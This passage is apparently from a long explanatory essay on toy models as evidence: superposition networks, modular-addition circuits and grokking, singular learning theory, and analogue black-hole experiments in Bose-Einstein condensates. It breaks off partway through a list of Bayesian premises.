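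Shi and colleagues point out that the published curves come from single runs, without error bars. Bhagat and colleagues acknowledge that 0.0833 is strictly the naive loss for clean labels, and they did not calculate how well a naive network could do if it adjusted to the noise. This omission does not affect the most important comparison, where *M* is zero, because the labels there are clean.

The reanalysis also explains the puzzle about sparsity. Networks learn one solution when trained on sparse inputs and a different one when trained on dense inputs, where many are active at once. Braun and colleagues tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on, so they didn't see how badly the sparse solution performs on dense inputs.

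Braun and colleagues had reported that the parameter-decomposition method found a separate part for each of the 100 functions. That result still holds for this network, but it is much weaker evidence than it first seemed that the method can handle computation in superposition, because the network probably did not contain any.

### Changing the loss function

The failure without mixing did not show that 50 neurons cannot compute 100 ReLUs. Training might instead have converged on the naive strategy. Lucius Bushnaq, another author of the original paper, suggested changing the loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried this in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection, which left clean labels, and trained the network to minimize the fourth power of the error instead of the square.

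Sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones, because each active input slightly affects the outputs for other inputs. The squares of one error of 1 and of a hundred errors of 0.1 both add up to 1, so squared error favours neither. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.01 respectively, so fourth-power loss strongly favours the small errors.

Under squared error, the network again learned only half of the functions. Under fourth-power loss, it learned all 100 about equally well. To measure evenness, the authors divided the standard deviation of the error across functions by its mean. This ratio was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the five higher exponents they tried, from 2.5 to 8. The ratio barely changed across ten training runs.

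Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the network does this. Each input has a *codeword*, a set of five to seven neurons to which it has large positive weights, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. An active input switches on its codeword neurons, and the output layer computes that input's output from those same neurons. Other inputs whose codewords overlap with the active one's also get a small false signal in their outputs. The network limits this error by scaling down all its outputs, to about 81 percent of the correct value. When they moved one input's pattern of activity onto another input's codeword neurons, the largest output was the second input's in every pair they tested.

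If this account is right, a simple recipe should reproduce the network. The authors' recipe uses three numbers: one weight for all connections inside codewords, one for all connections outside them, and a scale for the output layer, whose weights otherwise follow from the input weights. With the trained network's codewords, the recipe produced a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network. But those codewords amount to 5,000 yes-or-no entries copied from the trained network, so the three numbers might have contributed little to this result. The authors therefore also designed their own codewords, each five neurons long, and applied the same recipe.

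| Network | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Recipe with trained codewords | 1.13 |
| Recipe with designed codewords, evenly shared neurons, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| Recipe with random codewords, overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Recipe with designed or random codewords, overlaps not reduced | 1.67–1.90 |
| Half the functions exact, constant offset on the rest | about 26 |
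| Half the functions exact, the rest ignored | about 28 |

Raising errors to the fourth power exaggerates these ratios, since a loss 28 times as high corresponds to errors only about 2.3 times as large. Even so, the best designed code did as well as the copied one, so the exact codewords matter little as long as they overlap little and share the neurons evenly. This is much better evidence than the low loss alone, because the recipe could have failed. The remaining 12 percent depends on small variations in individual weights that the authors do not fully understand.

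They also put the random 1,000-dimensional embedding back, still without the residual connection, and the network learned the same solution. Replacing the transposed matrix with an exact inverse, which removes the garbling that had produced the earlier advantage, changed the loss by less than one percent.

### Checks from other networks

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained 400 small networks and found the same split between the two losses at several sizes. They measured how much features leak into one another under the best linear readout and compared this with a mathematical minimum. Networks trained with fourth-power loss came within 0.1 percent of the minimum, while those trained with squared error were roughly 19 to 32 times above it.

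The trained networks came within 0.1 percent of a theoretical optimum, but random codes that had never been trained came within 2 percent, so closeness to the optimum is weak evidence that training found an excellent design. A more demanding measure is how many features can be active before a linear readout is no longer guaranteed to detect them all. With 50 neurons, the threshold was about 4.5 for trained networks and 3.2 for random codes. With 400 neurons, it was 10.5 and 8.9, so the relative benefit of training shrank from 42 to 18 percent. Borobia and colleagues also examined 40 weight matrices taken from released language models and from sparse autoencoders, tools that estimate a model's feature directions. All 40 were further from the optimum than a random code of the same shape, so the toy's near-perfect geometry did not carry over to them.

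Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, found similar codewords in a network with a different task. The network receives a weighted mixture of several tokens from a large vocabulary and must assign equal probability to each of them and none to any other token. A Bloom filter is a data structure that records a set by marking a few positions for each member. It accepts any item whose positions are all marked, so it never misses a member but sometimes accepts a nonmember. Gibson's network made the same kind of error when it occasionally gave probability to a token outside the mixture. In the cases Gibson examined, the codewords of the tokens in the mixture together covered the extra token's codeword. Few rival explanations would predict such a specific error.

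Gibson's network also learned its codewords without fourth-power loss, using a measure of the difference between probability distributions that is closely related to the usual training loss for language models. That makes the result somewhat more relevant to language models, but Gibson warns that the explanation is incomplete and that a toy network doesn't directly show what larger models do. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also leave open whether their solution would appear in networks with several layers, where small errors could build up from one layer to the next. Hänni and colleagues' construction needs extra layers to correct such errors, and the one-layer toy has none. Borobia and colleagues cite separate work by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that reports signs of this kind of error correction in large language models, which is direct evidence on whether findings from the toy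 carry over to them.

### Testing for an unintended ingredient

Researchers can use Bhagat and colleagues' procedure on other toy experiments. They remove the suspected cause, vary its strength, and try to build a rival from that cause alone.

Removing the ingredient shows whether the result needs it. Removal can mislead because it may also disrupt training, so it was useful to also move an already trained network to clean labels. Varying the ingredient's strength is a harder test for the rival explanation if that explanation predicts a particular curve, such as a loss that falls and then rises. Building a rival shows whether the ingredient is sufficient, as the random traders did for market efficiency. If the rival only partly succeeds, as the network built from *M* did, that should leave some doubt about the rest of the effect.

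The same steps can support a claim as well as undermine it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that their result held when they removed the noise. They also varied the exponent and found that the change occurred just above 2, and they built working networks using only the proposed mechanism.

All of this requires someone to suspect the right part of the model. The original paper's diagram showed both the residual connection and the random embedding, and neither looked likely to help the network. Bhagat and colleagues could expose the noise because the toy model was simple enough to rewrite exactly as one short equation, which nobody can yet do for a large language model.

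## Networks trained on modular addition and group operations

Researchers have also analyzed the inner workings of small networks trained on *modular addition*. The sum of two numbers modulo 7 is the remainder after dividing their ordinary sum by 7, so 5 + 4 gives 2. The task has a finite number of questions with exact answers, and mathematicians have understood it for centuries, yet researchers have proposed several explanations of the same networks. Some have also looked for the toy mechanism in large language models, which directly tests the claim that findings from toy networks transfer to larger ones.

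The task became popular because of *grokking*, a delayed jump in test accuracy during training. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on part of an arithmetic table and tested them on the rest. The networks soon answered every training question correctly, but their test accuracy stayed low until much later, when it rose sharply. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reproduced this with addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Their network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and needed around 10,000 passes through them before it could answer nearly all the rest.

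### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. For addition modulo 7, each step is about 51.4°, so 5 sits at about 257° and 4 at about 206°. These angles add up to 463°, which is one full turn plus 103°, the position of 2.

The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, not the angle itself, so it combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

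cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

It then gives each possible answer a score, called a *logit*, equal to the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. For 5 + 4, the answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the other answers score below zero.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the steps are so small that the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998. Using several circles at once widens the gap between the right answer and its neighbours. On a circle of *frequency* *k*, each number is *k* steps from the last instead of one. Nanda and colleagues' main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

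A weighted sum of these five waves explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested the explanation by deleting parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70 percent, so the parts left out of the explanation had, on balance, been raising the loss.

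The explanation also made grokking look less sudden. The network memorized its training examples during the first 1,400 passes, then gradually built the rotation mechanism until about pass 9,400, with no visible improvement on test questions. Test loss fell only when *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorized. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when this would happen, and their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization. According to *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Andrey Gromov's networks grokked without any regularization, so the role of weight decay seems to depend on the set-up.

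### A second algorithm on the same circles

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described a rival method in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They called the rotation method the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". A pizza network averages the two inputs' positions on the circle to get the midpoint between them. Doubling the midpoint's angle about the centre gives the angle of the sum.

The drawback is that the midpoint of two nearly opposite points lies close to the centre, so the signal is weak. Its strength is the absolute value of the cosine of half the angle between the inputs. On the seven-number circle, the strength is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, which has the same sum. On a circle of frequency 2, the strengths are 0.62 and 0.90, so a second circle can compensate where the first is weak.

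The clock and pizza algorithms both place numbers on circles and produce waves that peak at the right answer. Much of the evidence for the clock would therefore also appear in a pizza network, and finding circles does not show which calculation a network performs. The clock's scores depend only on the sum of the inputs, while the pizza's scores also depend on how far apart the inputs are. Zhong and colleagues found that transformers with ordinary attention, which adjusts how much each input counts, tended to learn the clock, while those that always weighted the inputs equally tended to learn the pizza.

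### Two explanations of permutation networks

A *group* is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Examples include addition modulo 113 and S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five items. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks use the same method for every group.

Their method comes from representation theory, which represents each operation as a matrix, so that combining two operations means multiplying their matrices. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, which gives the clock. For inputs *a* and *b*, the network is supposed to look up two matrices, multiply them and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer *c*. It scores each *c* by the *character* of *abc*⁻¹, the sum of the diagonal entries of its matrix, which is largest when *c* is the right answer.

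This predicts that the network's scores are sums of characters. Chughtai and colleagues found that two characters explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the scores of a network trained on S5. One came from the *sign* representation, which records whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the other from the *standard* representation, which uses four-by-four matrices. The tables of input weights used only 17 of the 120 dimensions available, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the standard matrices. Keeping only the predicted part of the scores reduced the loss by 70 percent.

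Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reverse-engineered networks trained on S5 and S6 and reported a different algorithm. It relies on *cosets*, each of which contains all the operations that share a certain kind of property, such as moving item 3 to place 1.

A network can check whether a combined rearrangement belongs to this coset without multiplying matrices. If *b* is applied first and then *a*, item 3 ends up in place 1 exactly when *b* moves it to the place whose contents *a* moves to place 1. If each of the five places has a different number, a neuron can take the number of the place where *b* puts item 3 and subtract the number of the place whose contents *a* moves to place 1. The difference is zero only when the combined rearrangement is in the coset. Two ReLU neurons that compute this difference with opposite signs both output zero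 in that case, and at least one is active otherwise. Enough checks of this kind identify the combined rearrangement.

The two accounts share most of their predictions. The rearrangements that move item 3 to place 1 form a coset, and one entry of a five-by-five matrix of zeros and ones records whether a rearrangement belongs to it. These matrices contain the standard representation plus a constant, so a network that checks such cosets would use the same 16 dimensions. If each possible answer gets a point for every item it puts in the right place, its score is exactly the standard character plus one. The even rearrangements also form a coset, which accounts for the sign representation. The match with characters, the 17 dimensions and the success of the deletions are therefore about as probable under either account. Their Bayes factor is close to 1, as with the efficiency of human and random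 traders in a double auction.

The two algorithms do differ in what happens inside the neurons. If neurons multiply general matrices, a neuron's input could take a different value for each of the 120 rearrangements, whereas in the coset circuit described above, each of the two inputs contributes only five different values. Stander and colleagues concluded that their networks had found the subgroups of S5 and S6 and used them to organize the calculation. They also presented the disagreement as a warning about interpretability research, since two teams had studied the same small problem and reported different algorithms.

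### Proofs as a test of explanations

Wilson Wu and colleagues combined the two accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). They found that the neurons' weights pick out vectors from a finite set, and that the representation's matrices only permute this set. In the standard representation of S5, for example, the vectors can be the five corners of a four-dimensional pyramid. Every permutation of the five items moves corners onto corners, and the permutations that take one given corner to another form a coset. The matrices and the cosets therefore describe the same structure, but the network does not need to do general matrix multiplication.

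They then compared explanations by turning them into proofs of a network's accuracy. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs is enough to prove its accuracy on S5. A correct explanation should allow a shorter proof, because it shows which calculations repeat and which parts of the network can do little to lower accuracy. If the explanation leaves out something important, the proof is either longer or guarantees a lower accuracy.

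Their explanation gave a proof that ran about three times as fast as checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained on S5. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

This is a more severe test than explaining 84.8 percent of the variance, because the proof has to limit how much the unexplained part could reduce accuracy. It is less decisive against the earlier accounts, because failing to find a short proof may mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that nobody has found the right proof. The unified account also gave no guarantee that strong for more than half of the networks. A proof of accuracy applies to a fixed set of inputs, which is easy to write down for S5 and very hard for a language model.

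### One abstract algorithm, many circuits

Chughtai and colleagues tested universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits. All their networks seemed to use group representations, but which ones they learned, and in what order, varied between training runs. Reverse-engineering one network therefore did not reveal the exact circuit in another trained on the same task.

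Earlier studies had found that simple one-layer networks use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers in the modular system, while transformers use far fewer. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken and colleagues argued that at a more abstract level all of these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. A prime modulus such as 113 has no useful exact cosets, so neurons respond to approximate ones, and each frequency rules out some of the remaining answers.

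The theory predicts that deeper networks need only about as many frequencies as the logarithm of the number of possible answers, and the experiments matched this prediction. The number of frequencies could easily have grown faster, so the match is good evidence for the theory. However, the clock and pizza algorithms both count as versions of the abstract algorithm, so confirming it doesn't show which of them a network uses.

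He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out in more detail how the neurons cooperate. They trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons on the full table of sums modulo 23. Each neuron learned one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. Each neuron's input and output weights followed cosine waves, and the starting angle of the output wave was twice that of the input wave.

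The doubling is easy to derive for neurons that square their input. A neuron with frequency *ω* and starting angle *φ* receives

cos(*ωx* + *φ*) + cos(*ωy* + *φ*) = 2 cos(*ω*(*x* − *y*)/2) cos(*ω*(*x* + *y*)/2 + *φ*).

Squaring the last cosine doubles its angle, which produces a wave in *x* + *y* with starting angle 2*φ*. If the neurons' starting angles are evenly spread, the unwanted terms cancel, and the score for answer *j* is proportional to

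cos²(*ω*(*x* − *y*)/2) cos(*ω*(*x* + *y* − *j*)).

The first factor is the square of the Pizza algorithm's signal strength. Summing all the frequencies with equal weight gives a peak at *x* + *y* and two false peaks, half as high, at 2*x* and 2*y*, so the algebra predicts which wrong answers will score highest. He and colleagues proved their main results for squaring neurons but ran most of their experiments with ReLU neurons, so the theory's assumptions did not guarantee that its predictions would match the experiments.

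A poor match between theory and experiment can also mislead. Researchers had found a messy spread of frequencies in networks trained to multiply modulo a prime, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to analysing the networks with the Fourier transform suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number except zero is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Ordering the numbers by exponent reveals a few clean frequencies and a clock in the same networks.

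*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating model trained on pictures of modular sums grokked and learned periodic features that combine through the same trigonometric identities.

### Mean-field theory and singular learning theory

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes grokking to a change in how networks learn. Early in training, a network behaves almost as if its features were fixed. The paper proves that a learner in this state, if it treats all the numbers alike, must see a constant fraction of the whole addition table before it can do well on modular addition. Once the network's features change, it can learn from far fewer examples.

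*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) compares grokking to vapour condensing into water. Its *mean-field* theory replaces the effect of all the other neurons on one neuron with an average, an approximation that becomes exact in an infinite-width limit. The theory predicts the probability distribution of each neuron's weights after long training with noise.

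In calculations for a network of 1,000 neurons adding modulo 401, the weights fluctuate around zero when the noise variance is above about 0.227. Between 0.227 and 0.175, some neurons specialize in the task while others do not, and the network's error falls by 30 percent. Below 0.175, nearly all the neurons specialize.

The mathematician and physicist Dmitry Vaintrob writes in a forum post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, that the exact predictions of a mean-field paper, apparently the one by Rubin and colleagues, "are confirmed by experiment". Rubin and colleagues did compare their theory with 200 trained networks, and the match improved as they scaled the networks up, but those networks were learning a cubic polynomial. For modular addition, they solved their equations numerically and called the results consistent with Gromov's experiments. Mohamadi and colleagues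 say in a footnote to *Why Do You Grok?* that, in their experience, gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's solution.

The theory for modular addition also assumes training on the whole addition table, which leaves no unseen examples on which a network could grok. The theory adds a special penalty on the weights to make the equations easier to solve, although a more natural penalty gave qualitatively similar results. If this is the paper Vaintrob means, his description overstates how directly experiments have tested the theory on modular addition.

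Vaintrob uses the mean-field result to criticize *singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Near a solution, the volume of settings with error below *ε* shrinks roughly like *ε* to the power *λ* as *ε* goes to zero. In an ordinary statistical model *λ* is half the number of parameters, and in a singular one it is smaller. Given enough data, Bayesian learning favours solutions with a smaller *λ* among those that fit equally well.

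Vaintrob accepts the theorem but doubts that it applies to real networks with realistic amounts of data, partly because singularities are fragile. If the loss is *w*⁴ for a single weight *w*, *λ* is 1/4. Adding 0.0001*w*² changes *λ* to 1/2, although the added term would make a noticeable difference to learning only after something like a hundred million examples. A tiny error in a model of the loss can therefore change the theory's prediction for unlimited data. Vaintrob also argues that the amount of data needed to guarantee that the theory holds can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

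Vaintrob grants that such approximations often work, but thinks they fail for modular addition. In the mean-field account, each neuron draws its weights from the same distribution and adds a fixed amount to the *free energy*, which measures how strongly Bayesian learning favours a solution. That amount is a numerical integral over the distribution and need not be rational, whereas in singular learning theory *λ* is always rational. He concludes that the theory's predictions are wrong even as a first approximation. He still values experiments that estimate *λ*, including his own with Nina Panickssery on modular addition, but thinks they measure something more general than singularities.

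By July 2026 nobody had replied directly beneath his post. The closest thing to an answer is an independent paper by Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They derived *λ* = *K*(3*p* − 1)/2 for networks of *K* squaring neurons that add modulo *p*. Their estimates of *λ* from trained networks grew in proportion to both *K* and *p*, as predicted. Estimates made from training data alone rose and then fell as networks began to generalize.

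This does not settle the dispute. Vaintrob's mean-field account also implies a quantity that grows in proportion to the number of neurons, so that growth doesn't distinguish the theories. The formula also gives nearly the same value as the one for an ordinary model, which is half the number of parameters. With 1,024 neurons and *p* = 53, the two values are 80,896 and 81,408. Cullen and colleagues call their formula a reference value and warn that trained networks may fall below it.

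Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict how long grokking takes, using a hypothesis borrowed from chemistry that links the delay to the change in free energy. Among the 168 of 500 trained networks that grokked, the relationship had the predicted direction but explained little of the variation. On a second toy system, its direction depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions. Because the link to chemistry was an addition to singular learning theory, these weak results are little evidence for or against the theory itself.

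### Addition in language models

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark looked for the clock algorithm in three language models with six to eight billion parameters. Their paper, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reports that the models represent numbers on a kind of helix, which combines circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers with a straight line that tracks size. When the researchers replaced internal activations with values calculated from a fitted helix, the models kept much of their ability to add.

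This is an independent test of part of the toy account, because the models learned from ordinary text and the earlier experiments did not guarantee that they would represent numbers as points on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add with the clock algorithm, but could not isolate the step that turns the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum.

The same year, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they replaced parts of the model with a more interpretable approximation and followed which internal features influenced the answer. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum. Another computed the last digit, using features that act like entries in a memorized table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The two pathways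 combined to give 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one.

Finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10. If a rough estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, only one of them has the right last digit. This resembles the abstract algorithm of McCracken and colleagues, which combines several partial clues to rule out all but one answer.

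Like the toy networks, language models represent numbers periodically and use several periods at once. But their periods fit the decimal system, whereas the toy networks' frequencies vary between training runs. Ordinary addition also requires tracking how large the numbers are, which modular addition does not. Neither study examined whether the language models had grokked addition during training.

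The evidence for the trigonometric calculation itself is weaker. Anthropic's researchers described lookup tables, while Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a clock. The two teams studied different models, but their methods may also explain part of the difference. Fitting smooth curves works well for finding a helix, while a method that splits activity into separate features may divide the same circle into pieces that look like table entries. As with the clock and pizza algorithms, finding circles does not establish what the model calculates with them.

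## Sonic black holes, magnets and fluids: when one system stands in for another

Researchers could look for the clock algorithm in language models because they can inspect the models' inner workings. Physicists can't inspect black holes this way, so some have built laboratory systems in which, according to theory, sound obeys the same equation as a simple quantum field near a black hole. Philosophers disagree about whether these systems provide any evidence about black holes.

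### A prediction nobody can measure

In 1974, Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should glow faintly. A black hole's *horizon* is the boundary of the region from which not even light can escape. According to Hawking's calculation, quantum effects near the horizon produce pairs of particles. One particle escapes, and its partner falls in. The escaping particles have a *thermal* spectrum, the mix of energies that a warm body gives off, with a temperature of

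*T* = *ħκ*/2π*k*.

Here *ħ* and *k* are Planck's and Boltzmann's constants, and *κ* measures the strength of gravity at the horizon. Heavier black holes have a smaller *κ*, so they are colder. *Observing Hawking radiation in Bose-Einstein condensates via correlation measurements* (2012) puts the temperature at about 10⁻⁷ kelvin for a black hole with the mass of the sun. The microwave background that fills the universe is at about 3 kelvin, some thirty million times hotter, and drowns out the signal.

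The calculation also has a weak step, known as the *trans-Planckian problem*. Radiation stretches as it climbs away from the horizon, by a factor that grows exponentially with time. Radiation that reaches a distant observer long after the black hole formed must therefore have started with a wavelength far below the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Physicists expect the theories behind the calculation to fail at that scale. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) quotes William Unruh, who asked whether anyone can trust a result that relies on "such absurd physical assumptions".

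### Sound in a flow that outruns it

In 1981, Unruh suggested studying sound instead. Sound travels at speed *c* relative to the fluid that carries it. If the fluid itself moves at speed *v*, a sound wave's position changes at *v* + *c* downstream and *v* − *c* upstream. Both cases satisfy

(d*x* − *v* d*t*)² = *c*² d*t*²,

which rearranges to

−(*c*² − *v*²) d*t*² − 2*v* d*x* d*t* + d*x*² = 0.

In general relativity, an expression like the one on the left is called a *metric*. The metric describes the shape of spacetime, and light follows paths along which the metric equals zero. Sound in a moving fluid therefore follows the same paths as light in a certain curved spacetime. Where *v* is greater than *c*, sound cannot travel upstream, so the place where the two speeds are equal acts as a horizon.

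Delhom and Giacomelli (2025), in *Analogue gravity with Bose-Einstein condensates*, give the full theorem. Small disturbances in the fluid obey the wave equation for a field in curved spacetime if the fluid has no viscosity, does not swirl, and has a density that depends only on its pressure. Hawking's calculation then carries over, with a temperature of

*kT* = (*ħ*/2π)(d*v*/d*x* − d*c*/d*x*),

evaluated at the horizon. The faster the flow overtakes the speed of sound, the hotter the radiation.

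The equation also requires sound of all wavelengths to travel at the same speed, which is not true of any real fluid at very short wavelengths. In the condensates that experimenters use, short waves travel faster than long ones, and some can escape from the supersonic region. The calculation for sound has its own trans-Planckian problem, because it traces the radiation back to wavelengths at which the equations of fluid flow no longer hold. But physicists understand the atoms that make up the fluid, so they can check whether the radiation appears anyway.

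### The Technion experiments

A *Bose-Einstein condensate* is a gas so cold that nearly all of its atoms share one quantum state. Jeff Steinhauer's group at the Technion holds a thin line of rubidium atoms in a laser beam and uses a second laser to sweep a sharp drop in potential energy along it. Atoms speed up as they cross the drop, and the gas thins, which lowers its speed of sound. In the experiment published in 2019, sound outside the horizon travelled at 0.52 millimetres per second while the gas flowed at 0.23, so the sound could escape. Inside, sound travelled at 0.31 while the gas flowed at 0.90, so the flow carried the sound away.

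Other disturbances in the gas can hide the escaping sound, so the group looks for pairs of sound waves that leave the horizon together, one on each side. The two waves reach matching points outside and inside the horizon at the same moment, so small deviations in density at those points should tend to occur together. Few other processes would link the two sides in this way. The group photographs thousands of condensates and calculates the correlation in density between every pair of points.

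Steinhauer (2015; journal version 2016), in *Observation of quantum Hawking radiation and its entanglement*, reported the predicted band of correlations after 4,600 runs over six days. The paper also reported that the high-energy pairs were entangled, meaning that their correlations were stronger than classical waves could produce. This conclusion assumed that waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated. The number of sound quanta outside the horizon fitted a temperature of 1.2 billionths of a kelvin, slightly above the predicted range. However, the correlations at long wavelengths implied about 3.6 times fewer pairs than expected, and the full correlation spectrum was not thermal. According to ScienceAlert's *A black hole in a lab has provided new evidence*, Ulf Leonhardt, who led an optical version of the experiment, considered the result a statistical anomaly. He later congratulated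 Steinhauer on the improved experiment.

For that experiment, the group reduced magnetic noise and redesigned the optics. They also chose a lower Hawking temperature, so that most of the radiation would have long wavelengths, which all travel at nearly the same speed. They were adjusting the experiment to satisfy the theory's assumptions better. *Observation of thermal Hawking radiation at the Hawking temperature* (Muñoz de Nova, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018) describes 7,400 runs with 8,000 atoms each. From the measured density, the group calculated the analogue of surface gravity, which predicted a temperature of 0.35 nanokelvin. At that temperature, the flow speed increases relative to the speed of sound by about 0.29 millimetres per second over each micrometre. The correlation spectrum they calculated from this temperature agreed very well with the measured spectrum, with no free parameters.

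The figure of 0.35 nanokelvin is therefore a prediction from the flow. The preprint gives error bars for the measured spectrum but not for the predicted temperature, and it does not fit a separate temperature to the spectrum. Isoard and Pavloff (2019), in *Departing from thermality of analogue Hawking radiation in a Bose-Einstein condensate*, modelled the same flow with a more complete theory and obtained a temperature about 15 percent lower, or 0.30 nanokelvin, which suggests how large the uncertainty might be.

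Isoard and Pavloff reproduced the measured correlations between points well, but they disputed that the spectrum was thermal. Turning those correlations into a spectrum requires matching each wavelength outside the horizon with its partner inside. The ratio between the two changes with energy, but if an analyst holds it fixed at its long-wavelength value, the resulting spectrum looks thermal. Isoard and Pavloff showed that this happens even with their own theoretical correlations, which came from radiation that was not fully thermal. They argued that the published analysis had held the ratio fixed and had also neglected a third outgoing wave. If they are right, the thermal shape at shorter wavelengths was a weak test, because the analysis would have produced a similar shape even if the radiation was not fully thermal. The temperature measurement is less affected, because all the methods agree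 at long wavelengths.

The Technion group disagreed in its next paper, *Observation of stationary spontaneous Hawking radiation and the time evolution* (Kolobov, Golubkov and colleagues, 2021). Short-wave effects should have added extra fringes to the correlation pattern, and the group saw none. The paper mainly examined how the radiation changes over time. Its preprint, *Spontaneous Hawking radiation and beyond* (2019), describes 97,000 runs over 124 days. The radiation built up after the horizon formed, then stayed roughly constant at six successive times, as Hawking's theory predicts for a stable black hole. During this period, the amount of radiation and the width of its spectrum both roughly matched the predicted temperature.

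A second horizon then formed further inside and stimulated much more radiation. The experiment ended as the region outside the black hole shrank, whereas a real black hole should itself lose mass and shrink. The analogy covers how waves move through a given flow or spacetime, but not how that flow or spacetime changes in response, which depends on the laws of fluids in one case and gravity in the other.

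These results are good evidence for the toy claim at long wavelengths, although all three experiments come from one laboratory. The transfer claim, that real black holes radiate as Hawking predicted, is much more controversial.

### Can a fluid be evidence about a black hole?

Steinhauer told a newspaper that such experiments could provide "experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction". The physicist Daniel Harlow said that they "won't teach us anything about black holes". Philosophers have defended versions of both views.

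Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued for confirmation in *Confirmation via analogue simulation* (2017). Since the shared equations alone could be a coincidence, they also appealed to universality, which here means that Hawking radiation does not depend on what the system is made of. In 2005, Unruh and Ralf Schützhold had shown that a wide range of short-distance physics leaves the radiation nearly unchanged if the system meets three conditions near the horizon. There must be a freely falling frame of reference, waves must start in their lowest-energy state in that frame, and they must evolve gradually enough to stay in that state until they approach the horizon's scale.

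Nobody knows whether black holes meet these conditions, and a theorem that assumes the conditions can't show that black holes meet them. Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, point out that Unruh and Schützhold themselves found exceptions that "do not appear to be unphysical or artificial".

Karen Crowther, Niels Linnemann and Christian Wüthrich went further and called the argument circular, because an inference from sound to black holes assumes that quantum field theory in curved spacetime describes black holes. In their view, this is what the experiment was supposed to support. Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, reply that this standard would rule out too much. Galileo inferred that the moon has mountains from the resemblance between its shadows and those of mountains on Earth. He had to assume that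 light travels in straight lines on the moon, which nobody had tested.

The example shows that an inference can rest on an untested assumption about the target and still give some support to its conclusion. But Galileo had good reason to think that light behaves on the moon much as it does on Earth. Physicists have much less reason to think that the unknown physics of very short distances affects a black hole the way atoms affect a condensate.

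Two intermediate positions allow weaker support. Grace Field denies that analogue experiments provide significant confirmation, but accepts that they could provide a small amount if researchers had independent evidence for the universality argument. Nappo and Cangiotti set universality aside and compare the experiments to testing a drug on mice. Results in mice are evidence about people because the two share relevant biology, even though no theorem connects them. Similarly, a condensate and a black hole both have a horizon, and in both the usual equations break down at short distances. If radiation survives the breakdown in a condensate, the trans-Planckian problem looks somewhat less threatening for black holes. Nappo and Cangiotti describe this support as limited and say that further evidence could defeat it.

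### A theorem with a ceiling

Dardashti and colleagues, now including Stephan Hartmann, put the argument into Bayesian form in the paper that quotes Unruh, which a journal published in 2019. It uses four statements:

- *X*: physics at ultra-high frequencies does not significantly affect the Hawking spectrum.
- *M*: the standard model of black holes, with quantum fields on a classical spacetime, describes real black holes adequately.
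- *A*: the corresponding model of the laboratory system describes that system adequately.
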